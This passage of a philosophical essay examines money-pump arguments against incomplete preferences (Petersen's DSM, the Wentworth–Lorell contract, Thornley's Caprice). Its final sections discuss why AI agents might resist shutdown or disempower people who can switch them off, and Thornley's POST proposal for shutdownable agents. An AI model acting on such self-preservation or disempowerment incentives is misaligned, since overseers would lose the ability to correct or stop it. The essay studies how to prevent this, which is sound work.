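The veto rule does worse if the worlds come in a different order. Suppose the agent starts with World 2, can swap it for World 1, and can then swap World 1 for World 3. The subagent at level 5 again vetoes the first swap, and Alice lives at 10 although the agent could have brought about World 3. Thornley made this kind of criticism in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he proposed that an agent should instead never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up World 3 may then stop at World 1 but can't take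 World 2. However, if an agent that starts with World 2 considers only the option in front of it, Thornley's rule also allows it to keep World 2 and miss World 3, because it never reaches the point of turning down World 3.

Thornley's rule makes the right choice depend on past choices. The economist Michael Mandler worked on related ideas long before, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005) and *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009). An indifferent agent can trade equally good options repeatedly and be no worse off, but an agent with gaps can end up with something worse than it started with, so it has to keep track of what it has given up.

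Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) combines this memory with foresight. Petersen was responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences pursue strictly dominated strategies, meaning that they choose one course of action when they would have preferred another that was available. The dispute arose from Thornley's proposal to give AI agents such preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that isn't strictly dominated by a plan that was available earlier.

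For a transitive ranking, we can write the rule as follows. Let P(n) be the set of plans available at choice n, and let "q ≻ p" mean that the agent strictly prefers q to p. DSM permits plan p at n if and only if:

(a) there is no q in P(n) such that q ≻ p; and

(b) for every earlier choice m on the way to n, no q in P(m) satisfies q ≻ pₘ, where pₘ is the plan of going from m to n and then following p.

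At the second choice in the two-step pump, World 2 satisfies (a), because World 1 doesn't beat it. It fails (b), because at the first choice the agent could have kept World 3. In the other order, the agent sees at the start that keeping World 2 is worse than moving to World 1 and then World 3, so it has to make the first move. The four rules allow these endings:

| Rule | Starting with World 3 (then 1, then 2) | Starting with World 2 (then 1, then 3) |
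|---|---|---|
| Any unbeaten option, one step at a time | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Veto rule | 3 | 2 |
| Thornley's rule, one step at a time | 1 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| DSM | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

DSM also avoids the loss in the Precaution Money Pump. The only unbeaten outcomes are Alice at 12 and no Alice with Bob unharmed, so the agent declines offers 1 and 2. It can accept offer 3 or safely decline it. At offer 4, it won't accept the version in which Bob loses a unit, because it could have had the same outcome without the loss. The agent doesn't have to guard against its own later choices.

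Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, starts from a possible conflict between Robert Aumann's view that completeness is neither accurate as a description of people nor compelling as a norm, and the common view that rational choices should be consistent over time. Petersen characterises the most permissive choice rule of the relevant kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Permissiveness matters because an agent could avoid losses by always choosing the outcome with Alice, say, but that would settle a question its preferences leave open. In both orders in the table, DSM excludes only World 2.

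### Which agents avoid losses

The forum version covers some intransitive rankings as well. It requires only strong acyclicity, also known as Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Writing "X ≿ Y" for "the agent prefers X to Y or is indifferent", the condition is:

if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

This condition rules out cycles like the one Shah exploited. As Petersen reports, Walter Bossert and Suzumura showed that a ranking satisfies it if and only if the ranking has a completion, which is a transitive ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills every gap. Any single critical level from 0 to 20 gives a completion for the three worlds. At level 5, the order from best to worst is World 3, World 2, World 1. At level 11, it is World 3, World 1, World 2, and at level 15, it is World 1, World 3, World 2. All three orders keep the preference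 for World 3 over World 2. If Worlds 2 and 3 are both exactly as good as World 1, no completion exists.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require preferences to be complete, and so doesn't require them to be transitive, only Suzumura consistent. He proposes Strong Maximality, the rule that Petersen adapts. It first eliminates every option to which the agent strictly prefers another, and then every option that the agent regards as equal to one already eliminated. Suppose an agent prefers World 3 to World 2, is indifferent between World 2 and a variant in which Bob and a neighbour have swapped places, but has a gap between World 3 and the variant. The agent doesn't prefer any option to the variant, but Strong Maximality still eliminates it because the agent is indifferent between it and World 2. For a transitive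 ranking such as the one given by a critical band, this second step never eliminates anything new. Bradley proves that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality to leave at least one option.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, opportunistic if it avoids pumps that merely allow a sure loss or a missed gain, and invulnerable if it is both. By Proposition 1, an agent that makes each choice without considering later ones is unexploitable under certainty if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it applies Strong Maximality. To force such an agent from World 3 to World 2, an exploiter would need a chain of steps that the agent strictly prefers to take. Together with the agent's preference for World 3 over World 2, those steps would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

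This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's forcing pump, which works only on an agent that looks ahead and distrusts its own later choices. A short-sighted agent would decline Alice at 11 as soon as it heard the offer. It could still decline offer 3 and then accept offer 4, so it can't be exploited, even though it isn't opportunistic.

The remaining results compare three ways of planning. A naive agent picks an acceptable plan from all those still open to it, without considering whether it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by working backwards. A resolute agent settles on a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to deviate.

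Proposition 2 is that a naive agent using DSM is consistent over time under certainty. A plan that is acceptable now will remain acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any continuation the agent later finds acceptable would also have been acceptable earlier. The agent can therefore reach all and only the outcomes that were acceptable at the start, which makes it opportunistic. Petersen acknowledges that this is not surprising, given the memory condition in the rule.

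Proposition 3 extends the result to uncertainty, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Under uncertainty, the agent has to compare whole plans. To see why, suppose the agent will choose between World 1 and World 2 if a coin lands heads, and between World 1 and World 3 if it lands tails. If each critical level c ranks plans by their expected value, the four plans compare as follows.

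| Plan | Expected value relative to World 1 |
|---|---|
| No Alice either way | 0 |
| Alice at 10 after heads, no Alice after tails | (10 − c)/2 |
| No Alice after heads, Alice at 12 after tails | (12 − c)/2 |
| Alice at 10 after heads, at 12 after tails | 11 − c |

The third plan is better than the second by 1 unit at every critical level, and no other pair is ranked, so DSM excludes the second plan from the start. But creating Alice at 10 after heads is also part of the fourth plan, and not creating her after tails is also part of the first. Both of those plans are acceptable, so an agent that remembered only which worlds it had turned down could follow the excluded plan without noticing. To avoid this, it has to remember its whole plan, including what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

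Sophisticated agents are harder to analyse because they work backwards, which normally requires a definite prediction at each later choice, and a gap doesn't provide one. Włodek Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into parts, each assuming a different answer at the later choice, and then comparing the solutions. According to Proposition 4, this procedure combined with ordinary Strong Maximality does not guarantee opportunism.

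The swapped variant of World 2 shows how it goes wrong. Suppose the agent can keep World 3 or go on to a choice between World 2 and the variant. If it assumes it would later choose World 2, it keeps World 3. If it assumes it would later choose the variant, it has a gap between World 3 and the variant, so it may go on. World 2 is no longer among the options when the agent compares the solutions, so nothing counts against the variant. Strong Maximality would have eliminated the variant if the agent had compared all three options together. Petersen traces the failure to these local comparisons. This example needs an intransitive ranking, so it doesn't arise for a critical band.

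Replacing Strong Maximality with DSM repairs the procedure. Under certainty, the sophisticated agent reaches an outcome that was acceptable at the start (Proposition 5). Under uncertainty, it is consistent over time even if the probability of an event depends on what it plans to do afterwards (Proposition 6). This can happen when a predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box based on what it expects the agent to do on seeing the money. Petersen gives no proposition for resolute agents because, with or without gaps, they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

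### Whether past choices should matter

DSM conflicts with Gustafsson's third premise, which rests on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. This principle says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both face a choice between World 1 and World 2, and only one of them has given up World 3 to get there. Under DSM, the agent who gave up World 3 must refuse World 2, but the other may take it. Gustafsson thinks the same choices must be rational for both agents.

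Gustafsson argues that the agent no longer has a reason to refuse World 2. The agent refused to plan for World 2 because World 3 was available and better. Now World 3 is gone, and the agent doesn't prefer World 1 to World 2. Gustafsson compares the lost opportunity to a sunk cost, a past expense that shouldn't affect what one does next. His point is more pressing in the coin toss case, where DSM lets a choice after tails depend on what the agent would have done after heads.

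Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice. The closest to DSM is the "Conservative Approach", on which the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. (DSM is looser, since it lets the agent switch to a different plan if that plan was also undominated.) He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the Conservative Approach, but he doesn't think it does, for the reason just given.

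The defenders' main reply is that DSM never requires an agent to act against its preferences. People go wrong by honoring sunk costs when they continue something they would now prefer to abandon. An agent that refuses World 2 gives up nothing it prefers. Its preferences didn't determine the choice, and taking its history into account ensures that it doesn't end up with something worse than it could have had.

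Letting history matter in this way does not let every agent escape money pumps. An agent with cyclic preferences who refuses a trade at some point must choose the option it prefers less, and DSM does not require that. If an agent has the cycle that Shah's payments produce, each of the four holdings is worse than another, so the agent has no acceptable plan to remember. Gustafsson notes that the Conservative Approach does not help against his main money pump for cyclic preferences.

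One can also resist the argument without giving up separability. Rabinowicz objects to the second premise, that an irrational sequence must include an irrational choice. Suppose an agent hesitates between critical levels 5 and 15. At level 15, World 1 is better than World 3, so moving from World 3 to World 1 is not irrational. At level 5, World 2 is better than World 1, so then moving to World 2 is not irrational either. But World 3 is better than World 2 at both levels, so neither level supports the whole sequence. Gustafsson replies that this example depends on short-sighted choice, and that if only the sequence is irrational, its irrationality could not guide the agent at any moment.

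Gustafsson once rejected the fourth premise himself. He suggested that taking World 2 is not irrational but makes the earlier decision to give up World 3 irrational. Bader has suggested much the same. On this view, an agent that stops at World 1 has done nothing wrong. Gustafsson now finds it implausible that the rationality of a choice could depend on later events.

These arguments concern what rationality requires, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's charge and Thornley's reply concern what capable artificial agents would do. An agent can reliably avoid World 2 without being rationally required to. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz also stresses that it is rational to expect oneself to keep to a plan in such cases. If so, an agent that gives up World 3 knowing that it will stop at World 1 seems to have no reason for caution. Gustafsson answers that his four premises don't refer to the agent's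 beliefs, so they apply even if the agent is certain how it will choose. That is true, but it makes the premises look too strong, since together they imply that an agent is irrational even when it foresees no loss and suffers none.

So Gustafsson's argument gives someone who already accepts separability a reason to reject gaps. It doesn't show that gaps lead to losses, because an agent that uses DSM can have gaps and lose nothing. An agent with gaps but no such rule can still be exploited.

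### Known choices and stable preferences

Petersen's guarantees apply to an agent that knows the structure of its decision problem or can at least assign probabilities to the possible structures. Without that knowledge, an agent can miss a gain it could not foresee. If it keeps World 2 and only later learns that moving to World 1 would have led to an offer of World 3, DSM could not have helped. A complete ranking with a critical level of 5 would not have helped either, because it ranks World 2 above World 1, so the agent would still have kept World 2. Petersen discusses unforeseen options separately, along with whether repeated choices fill the gaps in an agent's preferences.

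The number of choices must also be finite. Gustafsson shows that an endless series of ever better offers can make even an agent with complete preferences forgo a sure gain, so agents without gaps need this restriction too. To handle uncertainty, Petersen uses Bradley's theorem that an agent with incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function for outcomes. He assumes that every pair has the same probability function, so all the incompleteness comes from the agent's values. A critical band fits this assumption, with one desirability function for each level in the band.

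The theorems also assume that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. A ranking of whole histories satisfies this assumption, but presentism doesn't, because a presentist starts to count Alice's welfare only when she is born. The theorems therefore don't cover a presentist who makes choices both before and after Alice's birth.

The theorems also count an outcome as a loss only if the agent itself ranks it as worse, so they guarantee less when the agent leaves more outcomes unranked. An agent that follows DSM but, like Bader, never ranks outcomes with different numbers of people may exchange a world of 1,000 people at welfare 30 for one of 1,001 people at welfare −30, provided no better world of 1,001 people was available. DSM would only prevent it from later accepting a world of 1,000 people with lower total welfare than the one it gave up.

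## The case that an agent with gaps will fill them

An agent that can keep its gaps without losing anything might still have a reason to fill them, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that it does. They start from an account of incomplete preferences that Wentworth had given four years earlier to defend such preferences.

### Rankings as committees

In Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an agent prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth thinks of the agent as a committee of two subagents that changes its pizza only if both agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each blocks one of the swaps. Because the agent's preferences contain no cycle, one could also complete them by ranking pepperoni above or below mushroom, but choosing one completion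 would treat the missing preference as a hidden fact about the agent.

A committee of this kind can represent any ranking that has no cycles. The smallest number of members that will do is the order dimension of the ranking, which is finite if there are finitely many options. For the critical band from 0 to 20, two members are enough, one with critical level 0 and one with critical level 20. As the critical level rises, the difference between the scores of two populations changes at a constant rate, so a population that is ahead at both 0 and 20 is also ahead at every level in between. (Bader's ranking needs only two members as well. One always favours the larger population and the other always favours the smaller, and both compare populations of equal size by total welfare.)

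A preferential gap leaves open whether an agent keeps what it has or switches, but Wentworth takes an agent with a missing preference to have a real preference for keeping what it has. He has in mind systems such as financial markets, where the trades a market will accept depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders. The traders never give wealth away to one another, so his committee follows the veto rule. He also leaves out uncertainty, which he calls a wide-open problem.

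### A contract between critical levels

Wentworth later withdrew his defence. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell present an argument they credit to Nate Soares, who works on AI safety. Wentworth had let the committee members trade but not make contracts, which would let them do better. In the new pizza example, two people share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least and the other likes it most. Starting with mushroom, they can't get to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because the first person vetoes the switch to anchovy and the second vetoes the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can get there if they agree to give up one veto each.

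The argument applies to preferences that Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete, where an agent prefers option B to option A but has no preference between A and a third option C, or between B and C. The small-improvement test uses the same pattern, with B as the improved version of A. Alice's worlds also fit it, with World 2 (Alice at 10) as A, World 3 (Alice at 12) as B and World 1 (no Alice) as C. A view is therefore strongly incomplete if creating Alice at 10 and creating her at 12 are both incomparable with not creating her. This is true whether the view limits gaps to a band or makes all populations of different sizes incomparable.

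The following example applies Wentworth and Lorell's contract to these worlds, though the example is not theirs. The committee has two subagents, with critical levels 0 and 20. The agent begins with a plan for either World 1 or World 2, with equal chance. When its plan is for World 2, it can switch only to World 1. When its plan is for World 1, it can switch only to World 3.

The level-0 subagent vetoes the switch from World 2 to World 1 because it would lose 10 units. The level-20 subagent vetoes the switch from World 1 to World 3 because it would lose 8 units. The agent therefore makes neither switch. Suppose instead that both subagents agree to drop these vetoes before they know which world they will start in. If they start in World 2, the agent moves to World 1, and if they start in World 1, it moves to World 3.

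| | Level 0 | Level 20 | Any level c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 − c |
| World 3 | 12 | −8 | 12 − c |
| Expected value with both vetoes | 5 | −5 | (10 − c)/2 |
| Expected value with neither veto | 6 | −4 | (12 − c)/2 |

Both subagents gain 1 unit, and so would a subagent with any other critical level. Alice has a one-half chance of existing with or without the contract, so the expected number of people is the same and the critical level cancels out. The contract only changes how well her life goes if she exists. Widening the band therefore gives no protection, even if it includes every real number, as Bader's ranking requires.

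An agent that has signed the contract chooses World 1 over World 2 and World 3 over World 1. Its ranking is now complete, with World 3 first, World 1 second and World 2 last. This ranking requires a critical level above 10, so that World 1 is better than World 2, and below 12, so that World 3 is better than World 1. The agent has given up the person-affecting restriction, because it now favours creating Alice at 12 although World 3 is not better for her than World 1 and leaves everyone else equally well off.

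The contract still leaves a narrow range of critical levels between 10 and 12. But if we add worlds in which Alice lives at 10.5 and 11.5, both are incomparable with World 1, even though the second is better than the first. This is strong incompleteness again, and a similar contract would narrow the range further. Repeating the process would eventually leave a single critical level.

The contract in the illustration is unusually simple because the chances are equal. Suppose instead that history starts in World 2 with probability one quarter. If both subagents dropped their vetoes, Alice would exist with probability three quarters instead of one quarter, and the level-20 subagent's expected value would fall from −2.5 to −6. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize. The level-0 subagent drops its veto for certain, and the level-20 subagent drops its own with probability one third. Alice then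 exists with probability one quarter, as before, but at 12 instead of 10, and both subagents gain half a unit. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some combination of probabilities always leaves the frequency of C unchanged, because dropping one veto makes C more frequent, dropping the other makes it less frequent, and both effects vary continuously with the probabilities. With such a combination, the contract only moves probability from A to B.

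Two times out of three, however, this randomized contract leaves the level-20 veto in place. The agent then prefers World 1 and World 3 to World 2 but has no preference between them. Wentworth and Lorell count this as maximizing utility, because the three worlds are no longer strongly incomplete and World 1 and World 3 can have the same utility. Without strong incompleteness, options fall into groups, and the agent has no preference within a group but a consistent preference between any two groups. In the population case, giving World 1 and World 3 the same utility would put the critical level at exactly 12. If we add a world with Alice at 13, the level-20 subagent also vetoes a move from World 1 to that world, and the strong incompleteness returns.

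Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent with such preferences gains by committing itself to more complete ones, and it can keep gaining this way until it maximizes a utility function. They say their presentation is intuitive rather than rigorous, and hope somebody else will make it rigorous.

### Better odds without a better outcome

If history starts in World 2, the contract replaces World 2 with World 1, and if it starts in World 1, the contract replaces World 1 with World 3. Neither change makes the world better or leaves anybody better off, so someone who accepts the person-affecting restriction might ask what is supposed to be good about signing.

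The contract improves the overall set of chances, from an even chance of World 1 and World 2 with the vetoes to an even chance of World 1 and World 3. Decision theorists call this kind of case opaque sweetening. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes two principles that give opposite answers to it. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble if, for each possible outcome, the gamble is at least as likely as the alternative to yield something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. This favours the contract. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer a gamble if it does not yield a preferred outcome in any state of the world, so the agent may turn the contract down.

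Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance with the case of someone who can't rank a career in law, which pays better, against a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble yields law on heads and poetry on tails. The other yields the reverse, plus a dollar either way. Whatever fulfilment the second gamble loses on tails it gains on heads, so neither gamble is better for fulfilment, but the second is better for money. The same reasoning seems to apply to Alice. Any reason for or against adding a life counts one way if history starts in World 2 and the opposite way if it starts in World 1, so these reasons cancel out. The remaining difference is that Alice, if she exists, lives at 12 instead of 10.

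We can reach the same verdict another way. Suppose we reverse the outcome with vetoes, so that the agent gets World 1 if history starts in World 2, and World 2 if it starts in World 1. Both arrangements give an even chance of the same two worlds. If they are equally good, the contract is better than both, because it matches the reversed arrangement when history starts in World 2 and yields World 3 instead of World 2 when history starts in World 1. Rejecting this conclusion requires caring which world goes with which starting point. That is hard to justify here, since the starting point is only a plan for a person who may never exist.

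Anyone who explains gaps by a range of critical levels, and lets each level rank gambles by expected value, has to accept that signing the contract is better than keeping both vetoes, because it is better at every level. Someone who thinks that populations are incomparable for deeper reasons might reject Stochastic Dominance. But Bader, the most thorough defender of such a view, argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that it should guide choices between lotteries even when some of their outcomes can't be compared. So he too has to accept that signing is better.

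### Whether the subagents would agree

Other writers on the forum LessWrong had drafted a similar argument before Wentworth and Lorell published theirs. In the earlier draft, an agent has two subagents that disagree about two options. A coin toss determines which option the agent starts with, and someone then offers it a dollar to switch to the other. If the subagents can veto the switch, the agent refuses and has an even chance of ending up with either option. Without vetoes, it would accept and have the same chances plus a dollar. An agent with gaps may therefore avoid every sure loss and still miss a gain.

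They point out that the two subagents are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither kept it. The same is true for Alice's worlds. The table below gives the change in each subagent's expected value compared with the case where both keep their vetoes, with the level-0 subagent's change listed first.

| | Level 20 keeps its veto | Level 20 drops its veto |
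|---|---|---|
| Level 0 keeps its veto | 0, 0 | +6, −4 |
| Level 0 drops its veto | −5, +5 | +1, +1 |

So intending to cooperate is not enough. The LessWrong writers list several conditions that could let the subagents escape the dilemma: they interact repeatedly with no known end, they can make binding commitments, they are copies of each other, or they can read each other's source code. The writers infer that an agent becomes more coherent as its subagents become more alike and better able to trust one another.

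Even subagents that can bind themselves may disagree about the terms. If the level-20 subagent drops its veto for certain, the level-0 subagent can offer to drop its own with any probability above 80% and still leave both better off. If it offers only slightly more than 80%, it gains close to 2 units and the level-20 subagent gains almost nothing. The level-20 subagent could instead insist on dropping its veto with a probability only slightly above five sixths, which would give it almost the whole gain. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining might break down, in which case the gaps remain.

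They also assume that the subagents have the same beliefs. Suppose the level-0 subagent thinks there is a 60% chance that history will start in World 2, while the level-20 subagent thinks the chance is 40%. The level-0 subagent then expects to lose 1.2 units if both vetoes are dropped, and the level-20 subagent expects to lose 0.8, because each thinks its own concession will probably be the one that matters. No choice of probabilities for dropping the vetoes would suit both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that subagents with different beliefs could make bets or buy insurance instead, and that this might restore the argument.

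Another difficulty is that the subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell call "inconsistent myopia". If the subagents always looked ahead, they would value a world partly for the offers it might lead to. Those values would change as time ran out or as the subagents learned more about future offers, so the contract would have to specify a policy for responding to offers instead of a fixed ranking. Alternatively, the foresight could come from a designer, from evolution or from the process that trains an artificial agent.

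Disagreement over terms and beliefs matters a lot for a market or a couple sharing a pizza, but less for a single agent with incomplete values. Such an agent has one set of beliefs across all its critical levels, and it contains no separate parties who could hold out for a bigger share or sign a contract. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the general point that even if a committee can represent an agent, the agent need not do everything a committee would do. The agent would therefore need its own reason to fill its gaps. It has one if its only alternative is to keep both vetoes, because it ranks the contract above them.

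Some people might still refuse, whatever the gain. Another commenter imagined a powerful being that visits a man before he has children. It tells him that once he has them, he will turn down a reward for going back in time and having different children, even though he now thinks other children would be just as good. Shouldn't he take a pill that keeps him as flexible as he is now? The commenter was horrified by the idea and concluded that we should fight this sort of pressure towards completeness. It's easy to sympathise, but the man wants to protect his attachment to people who already exist, which is different from a gap. He has no preference between the possible families before the children exist and strongly prefers the one he has afterwards, whereas a gap between whole histories would be the same before and after their birth.

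The LessWrong writers also describe a pressure against filling gaps. An agent that forms new preferences may accidentally create a cycle and become exploitable. If it has limited time or computing power, it has to weigh the gains it misses by leaving a gap against the risk of filling it inconsistently. A person-affecting agent faces this risk because the most natural way to fill the gaps between Alice's worlds is to call World 1 exactly as good as both World 2 and World 3, which creates the cycle that Shah exploited.

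### Getting the gain without the contract

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the contract repairs a fault in the veto rule rather than in the preferences. He generalised the rule from *There are no coherence theorems* into one he calls Caprice. An agent that follows Caprice never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good according to every subagent and better according to at least one. If several series remain, it picks among them arbitrarily.

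We can apply this rule to the illustration by listing the agent's plans before it knows where history starts.

| Plan | World if history starts in World 2 | World if history starts in World 1 | Expected value at level c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 2 | 1 | (10 − c)/2 |
| Accept both offers | 1 | 3 | (12 − c)/2 |
| Accept only the offer of World 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accept only the offer of World 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 − c |

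Refusing both offers is worse than accepting both at every critical level, so Caprice excludes it, as does DSM. The other three plans are all acceptable. The agent can choose a world without Alice wherever history starts, or a world with her wherever it starts, and neither plan is worse than any other. An agent that has signed the contract and completed its ranking must accept both offers. Both agents avoid the plan that the vetoes would have produced, but only the agent that signed the contract has had to form a preference between World 1 and World 3. If the agent that follows Caprice later faces a direct choice between those two worlds, it can still choose either.

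Wentworth answered that an agent usually doesn't know in advance which trades it will be able to make, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley replied that the agent only needs probabilities. If it thinks there's a 50% chance of a further offer, it can work out what it would do in each case and compare the resulting gambles. An agent with no idea that an offer might come can still miss a gain, but Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The contract has the same problem, because the subagents need to know how likely the various offers are before they can agree on probabilities for dropping their vetoes.

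Thornley concludes that the contract wouldn't lead an agent to fill its own gaps, whether or not it looks ahead. An agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated plans without filling its gaps. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices what it has missed, so nothing prompts it to fill them. He accepts that the argument works in one case, where a far-sighted designer chooses the preferences of a short-sighted agent. But a designer who wanted the agent to have gaps could leave them in, or make the agent far-sighted instead.

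Even a designer who has no such wish may have nothing to gain. Adapting one of Thornley's examples, suppose a short-sighted agent will choose between World 1 and World 2, and either of two situations is equally likely. In one, choosing World 1 leads to an offer of World 3. In the other, choosing World 2 leads to an offer of a better version of World 1, in which Bob gains a unit. If the designer makes the agent always choose World 2, it misses World 3 in the first situation. If the designer makes it always choose World 1, it misses the better version in the second. The chance of ending up with something worse than it could have had is one half either way, and it is also one half if the agent tosses a coin. Completing the ranking reduces this chance only if the designer knows that some kinds of offer are more common than others. (They usually will be, so this limits the argument without refuting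 it.)

Wentworth also noticed that the agent in Thornley's examples has no reason to fill its gaps, but never has a reason to keep them either. Thornley agrees that this is a problem. An agent that prefers World 3 to World 2 will normally resist a change that reverses this preference, because it would then choose World 2, which it now considers worse. But if it filled a gap by coming to prefer World 3 to World 1, it would only make choices that it already regards as acceptable. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because filling one gap can change other choices for the worse, but he was not convinced by the short version. He also suggests training an agent to value keeping its pattern of preferences as it is.

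For Alice's worlds, it seems right that an agent would not resist having its gaps filled. Suppose it could settle on a critical level of 11. It would then choose only plans that are best at that level, and no such plan can be worse than another available plan at every level in the band. So an agent that plans ahead would not pay a cent to avoid being given this critical level. It would not pay to acquire it either, since it can already carry out the same plans for free.

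## The case for building AI agents with deliberate gaps

A designer may have a reason to give an agent preference gaps even if the agent has no reason of its own to keep them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time or assesses how dangerous a defendant is, and future systems that take important actions without input from their designers.

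He begins with a theorem by Arrhenius, according to which every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six implications that most people would reject, such as the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic conclusion. The proof constructs a cycle of populations, each of which has to be better than the last if we want to avoid all six. Eckersley thinks the question is too uncertain and too politically contested for anyone to build one of these implications into a machine. Having the machine learn its values from people wouldn't help if it ended up with a complete ranking, because people's own comparisons lead round the same cycle. (He adds that some methods of learning from people may already commit a system to a more person-affecting view, because they pool the preferences of those who exist now.)

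Eckersley therefore proposes objectives that leave some comparisons open. When a human supervisor can't say which of two outcomes is better, existing methods either ignore the answer or treat the outcomes as about equally good. He thinks the supervisor is sometimes torn between aims that nobody can trade off against each other, and that the system's ranking should then have a gap. He proves that one gap is never enough to break a cycle. In the cycle formed by Alice's worlds, we can't leave a gap only between World 1 (no Alice) and World 3 (Alice at 12). World 3 is better than World 2 (Alice at 10), so if World 2 is at least as good as World 1, World 3 is better than World 1. We therefore have to give up both comparisons with World 1.

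Eckersley's other proposal is to give the system a probability for each comparison. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the n requirements in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/n or more. The cycle for Alice's worlds has three requirements, so the largest probability must be at least one third. The system can keep it at one third only by giving a one-third chance to World 3 being no better than World 2. If it is certain that World 3 is better, it must give at least one of the other two requirements at least a 50% chance of being false.

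Eckersley suggests that when such a system can't rank its options, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option, treat the options as equal or investigate further, but he considers none of these ideal. Petersen's rule, DSM, helps a little by excluding plans that are worse than others, but it doesn't determine the choice between a world with Alice and one without her.

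Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with a certain and open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception may be too broad, because it could include anyone able to turn the agent off. Suppose an agent hesitates between critical levels 0 and 20. It can probably do more good on either level if nobody can turn it off, so people with an off switch threaten both objectives. To be willing to be shut down, an agent would need gaps that concern shutdown itself, not just gaps between populations.

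### Why shutdown calls for a gap

Thornley proposes putting the gaps between courses of events that last different lengths of time. Designers don't want an agent to care how long it runs. If it prefers to run longer, it may resist shutdown, and if it prefers to stop sooner, it may misbehave so that people turn it off. But a complete ranking makes it hard to avoid both preferences. Suppose one course of events lasts one timestep and earns the user $3, while two others last two timesteps and earn $4 and $5. An agent that cares about the user's money prefers $5 to $4 over the same period, so if its preferences are complete, it can't be indifferent between the short course of events and both of the longer ones. The three worlds with and without Alice have the same structure.

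*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites more general theorems by Nate Soares and co-authors (2015) and by Thornley (2024). These theorems show that agents meeting certain conditions that seem harmless often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One of the conditions is completeness, so designers could avoid the theorems by building agents with incomplete preferences.

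Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a paper he last revised in July 2026, proposes a particular pattern of gaps. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Thornley calls the pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), and it has two parts:

1. when two trajectories are equally long, the agent often prefers one of them; and
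2. when their lengths differ, it never does.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose either with some probability.

This seems to imply that the agent would sometimes resist shutdown, at random. Thornley replies that outside training, agents choose between gambles, and that any competent agent assigns every trajectory length a nonzero probability whatever it does. An agent that assigned a length zero probability could never revise this in response to evidence, and would accept a bet that would lose it everything if that length occurred. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths, with different probabilities.

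### From POST to Neutrality+

POST doesn't cover gambles, so Thornley first extends it. Under the extended principle, the agent has preferences only between gambles that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. For gambles with no lengths in common, the lack of preference follows from POST and Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

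Gambles that share only some of their lengths are harder, and Thornley argues that the agent can avoid cyclic preferences only by having no preferences between them. He assumes that if the agent has any such preferences, it has them in clear cases. Suppose gamble A yields $3 and a length of one timestep in each of three equally likely situations. Gamble B yields $2 and one timestep in two of the situations, and $5 and two timesteps in the third. This looks like a clear case for preferring A, which is better in two situations and not worse in the other. But Thornley constructs a chain of six gambles in which the same reasoning favours A over B, B over the next gamble and so on, until it favours the last over A.

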